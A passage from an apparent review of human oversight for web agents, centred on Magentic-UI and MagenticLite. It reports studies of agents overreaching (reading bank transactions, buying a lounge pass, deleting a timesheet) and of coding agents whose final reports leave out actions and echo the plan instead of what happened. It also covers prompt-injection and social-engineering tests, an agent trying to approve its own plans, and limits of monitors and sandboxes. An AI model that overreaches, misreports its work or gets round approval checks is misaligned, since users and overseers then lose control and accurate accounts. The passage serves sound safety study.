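Isolation also does little to prevent harm outside the user's computer. An agent using a browser in a container can still order the wrong sofa, so Magentic-UI needs the action guard as well.

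### Testing the protections

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 scenarios that they had designed to be realistic. In the default configuration, none of the attacks succeeded.

| Type of scenario | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for sensitive information | 4 | In three, the agent asked permission, then failed because the file was not in the sandbox. In one, it complied, but the sandbox held nothing sensitive. |
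| Social engineering, such as a fake browser update | 7 | In six, the agents proposed a new plan and waited for approval. In one, they left the site and looked elsewhere. |
| Prompt injection in a file or web page | 12 | In nine, the agents proposed a new plan and waited for approval. In three, they ignored the injection. |
| Request to open Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own plans | 1 | Magentic-UI blocked the address. |

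The researchers then tested an experimental version with the protections switched off. Running on GPT-4o, the agents still resisted all the social engineering, but some prompt injections (text written to mislead a language model) succeeded.

Approval and isolation can each prevent harm that the other misses. The action guard can stop a purchase that the sandbox cannot prevent, and if a user carelessly lets an agent read a private file, the sandbox still keeps the file out of reach. The researchers did not report results with only one of these protections switched off, so it is unclear from their test how much each contributed.

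In 18 of the 24 scenarios, the agents asked for permission or for approval of a new plan. The published results do not describe what most of the 15 new plans proposed. A plan might have avoided the attack or included the attacker's instructions, and the test did not measure whether ordinary users would have noticed the difference.

The test was also small, and the team that built the defences chose the attacks. Even if the 24 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers can also study the defences and keep rewriting an attack until it works.

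### Before, during and after the task

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Magentic-UI supports all four practices with its list of allowed websites, plan editor, live browser and trace.

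Cocoa focuses on planning, but it uses a single agent and cannot rewrite the plan once work has started. CowPilot, a browser extension, focuses on execution and lets users pause and resume a web agent, but Mozannar and colleagues note that it has no shared planning or action approvals. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent released in January 2025, also lets users take control of the browser, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention.

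Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI as evidence that agents perform better with a person's help than alone. But Magentic-UI's evidence comes from simulated users and does not show which of the three designs is best.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, in which 48 people used four oversight strategies on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies gave people less of an advantage in correcting a problematic action once it was visible. Participants had the controls to step in, but whether they did so depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

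This supports Magentic-UI's emphasis on co-planning, because a plan can rule out a bad route before an agent takes it. It offers less support for live monitoring, where the user has to spot one bad action among many ordinary ones.

### How often people approve the wrong action

Approval prompts are supposed to draw attention to actions that need checking, but they prevent harm only if people refuse the wrong ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study, with the main measures and analyses fixed before the data came in. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending.

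Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of users had to approve every action. In a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

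| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved, out of those shown |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| A language model, which referred some to the user | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The second arrangement is the closest to Magentic-UI's action guard. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with only three necessary ones. Yet participants approved at least as large a share of the overreaching actions as people who were asked about every action. Fewer prompts did not make them more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

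Writing rules worked worst. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was at work. After adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The third row of the table is harder to compare, because participants saw only the actions their own rules set to "ask". Participants who wrote rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

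The 40% figure probably exaggerates how careless people were. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task had not called for it, even if the participant was happy with it. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call many users might welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Participants also had no real money or data at stake. Still, 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

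Other requests are hard to judge because the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and that request looks harmless.

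Eighty volunteers judged requests like this, each using one of four approval screens. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. Participants approved 24.2% with the fourth screen, which linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

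The study was exploratory, and the gap between the last two screens could be due to chance. The larger drop, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving people more information, but it also slowed their decisions. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 39 with the full log, and 33 with the linked steps.

### Approval fatigue

People who face too many prompts may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 of the 105, the agent acted without review, sometimes because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that approves everything. Without such a mode, users could face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it cannot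 show how common they are.

Fatigue also makes approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may only reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A system that wrongly treats such approval as a sign of trust might start asking less often. The paper also points out that agents usually look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected to that step but not if they objected to its purpose. Magentic-UI's users can only accept or deny an action, so they have to explain separately which of these they objected to.

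In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a broader objection, arguing that relying on agents erodes the skills and attention people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research, including Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of automated systems lose practice and are then least prepared when they have to step in. If this applies to web agents, short studies with new users will make oversight look more effective than it is after months of use.

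### Making oversight more reliable

One response is for the agent to ask for approval less often and at better-chosen moments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares ways of reducing prompts. Granting permanent permission saves effort but gradually widens what the agent can do unchecked. Of the methods the paper covers, only screening each action for risk is claimed to combine few prompts with high security. Magentic-UI's action guard is an early version of this method. But screening only determines which actions people see, and Yan's participants often approved actions that a model had correctly flagged.

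A second reply is to rely less on the user's judgement. An agent can work freely inside a sandbox and ask the user only when it needs something outside, though Wang, Li and Tian note that this works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Sandboxing also suits a coding agent better than a web agent, whose purchases and messages take effect outside the sandbox.

Software can also block some actions itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from, so it can recognise forbidden data in an innocent-looking attachment. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test without participants. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. They designed both the monitor and the test cases, so the monitor may do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

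A third response is to improve the evidence people see after a run. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) object that systems such as Magentic-UI require attention during the run, even though people delegate work so they don't have to watch it. They examined 96 web agent runs and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the pages the answer came from and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct the search right there.

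In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort participants needed for the tasks they completed correctly. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so it can miss important pages. Reviewing a run after it ends also can't prevent a payment that has already gone through.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such evidence. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with software logs of the agents' actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. They were no fuller when a person later had to correct the work, though a summary can reasonably leave out routine steps. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what had happened. Magentic-UI's trace is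 more useful for checking because it includes screenshots.

Mitchell and colleagues instead propose that designers slow people down at important moments, and that organisations rotate supervisors and train them to notice fatigue. Rotation might suit a company with a team of supervisors, but not one person booking a shuttle. Slowing people down also conflicts with Magentic-UI's aim of interrupting them as little as possible, unless the interruptions are rare and well chosen.

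### MagenticLite

In May 2026, Microsoft Research released MagenticLite, which uses small models that can run on the user's own hardware. Magentic-UI had relied on large models such as GPT-4o. MagenticBrain plans, writes code and delegates, and has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Fara1.5 operates the browser and comes in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The largest version completes more than 90% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, according to Microsoft Research.

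Running the models locally would mean that screenshots of the browser no longer have to go to an outside company. MagenticLite also has a different sandbox, a virtual machine called Quicksand, where it runs the browser and code. A virtual machine is generally harder to break out of than a container because it has its own operating system instead of sharing the host's.

MagenticLite still pauses for approval at "critical points", such as payments, logins and submissions that the user cannot undo. In the browser, Fara1.5 has learned to recognise these points, partly by training on artificial websites that imitate logins and irreversible actions. Magentic-UI used fixed labels and a separate judge instead. Letting the browsing model decide when to pause may be more efficient, but a web page that misleads the model about its task might also mislead it about when to stop.

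Microsoft Research adjusted the critical points in Fara1.5 after seeing how people used the earlier Fara-7B, so that they would no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. This addresses the complaint about needless prompts in Magentic-UI's user study. But the announcement gives no figures for how often Fara1.5 stops unnecessarily or fails to stop. The results of the 24 scenarios don't carry over to Fara1.5 either, because the models, checks and sandbox are different.

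Microsoft's Sentinel Steps feature lets an agent wait hours or days for something to change. Few people will watch an agent for that long, so the feature depends especially heavily on isolation and on the agent stopping at the right moment.

It is unclear whether MagenticLite's users can still edit a whole plan before work begins. The announcement describes step-by-step planning, and the introduction to the code, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, says users can "steer, approve, or take over at any point". Neither mentions an editable plan. Microsoft's project page for Magentic-UI lists co-planning, but it mixes features of the old and new systems. The original Magentic-UI, which has a plan editor, remains available separately. If MagenticLite has dropped the editor, its users no longer have the form of oversight that Chen and colleagues linked to fewer problematic actions.
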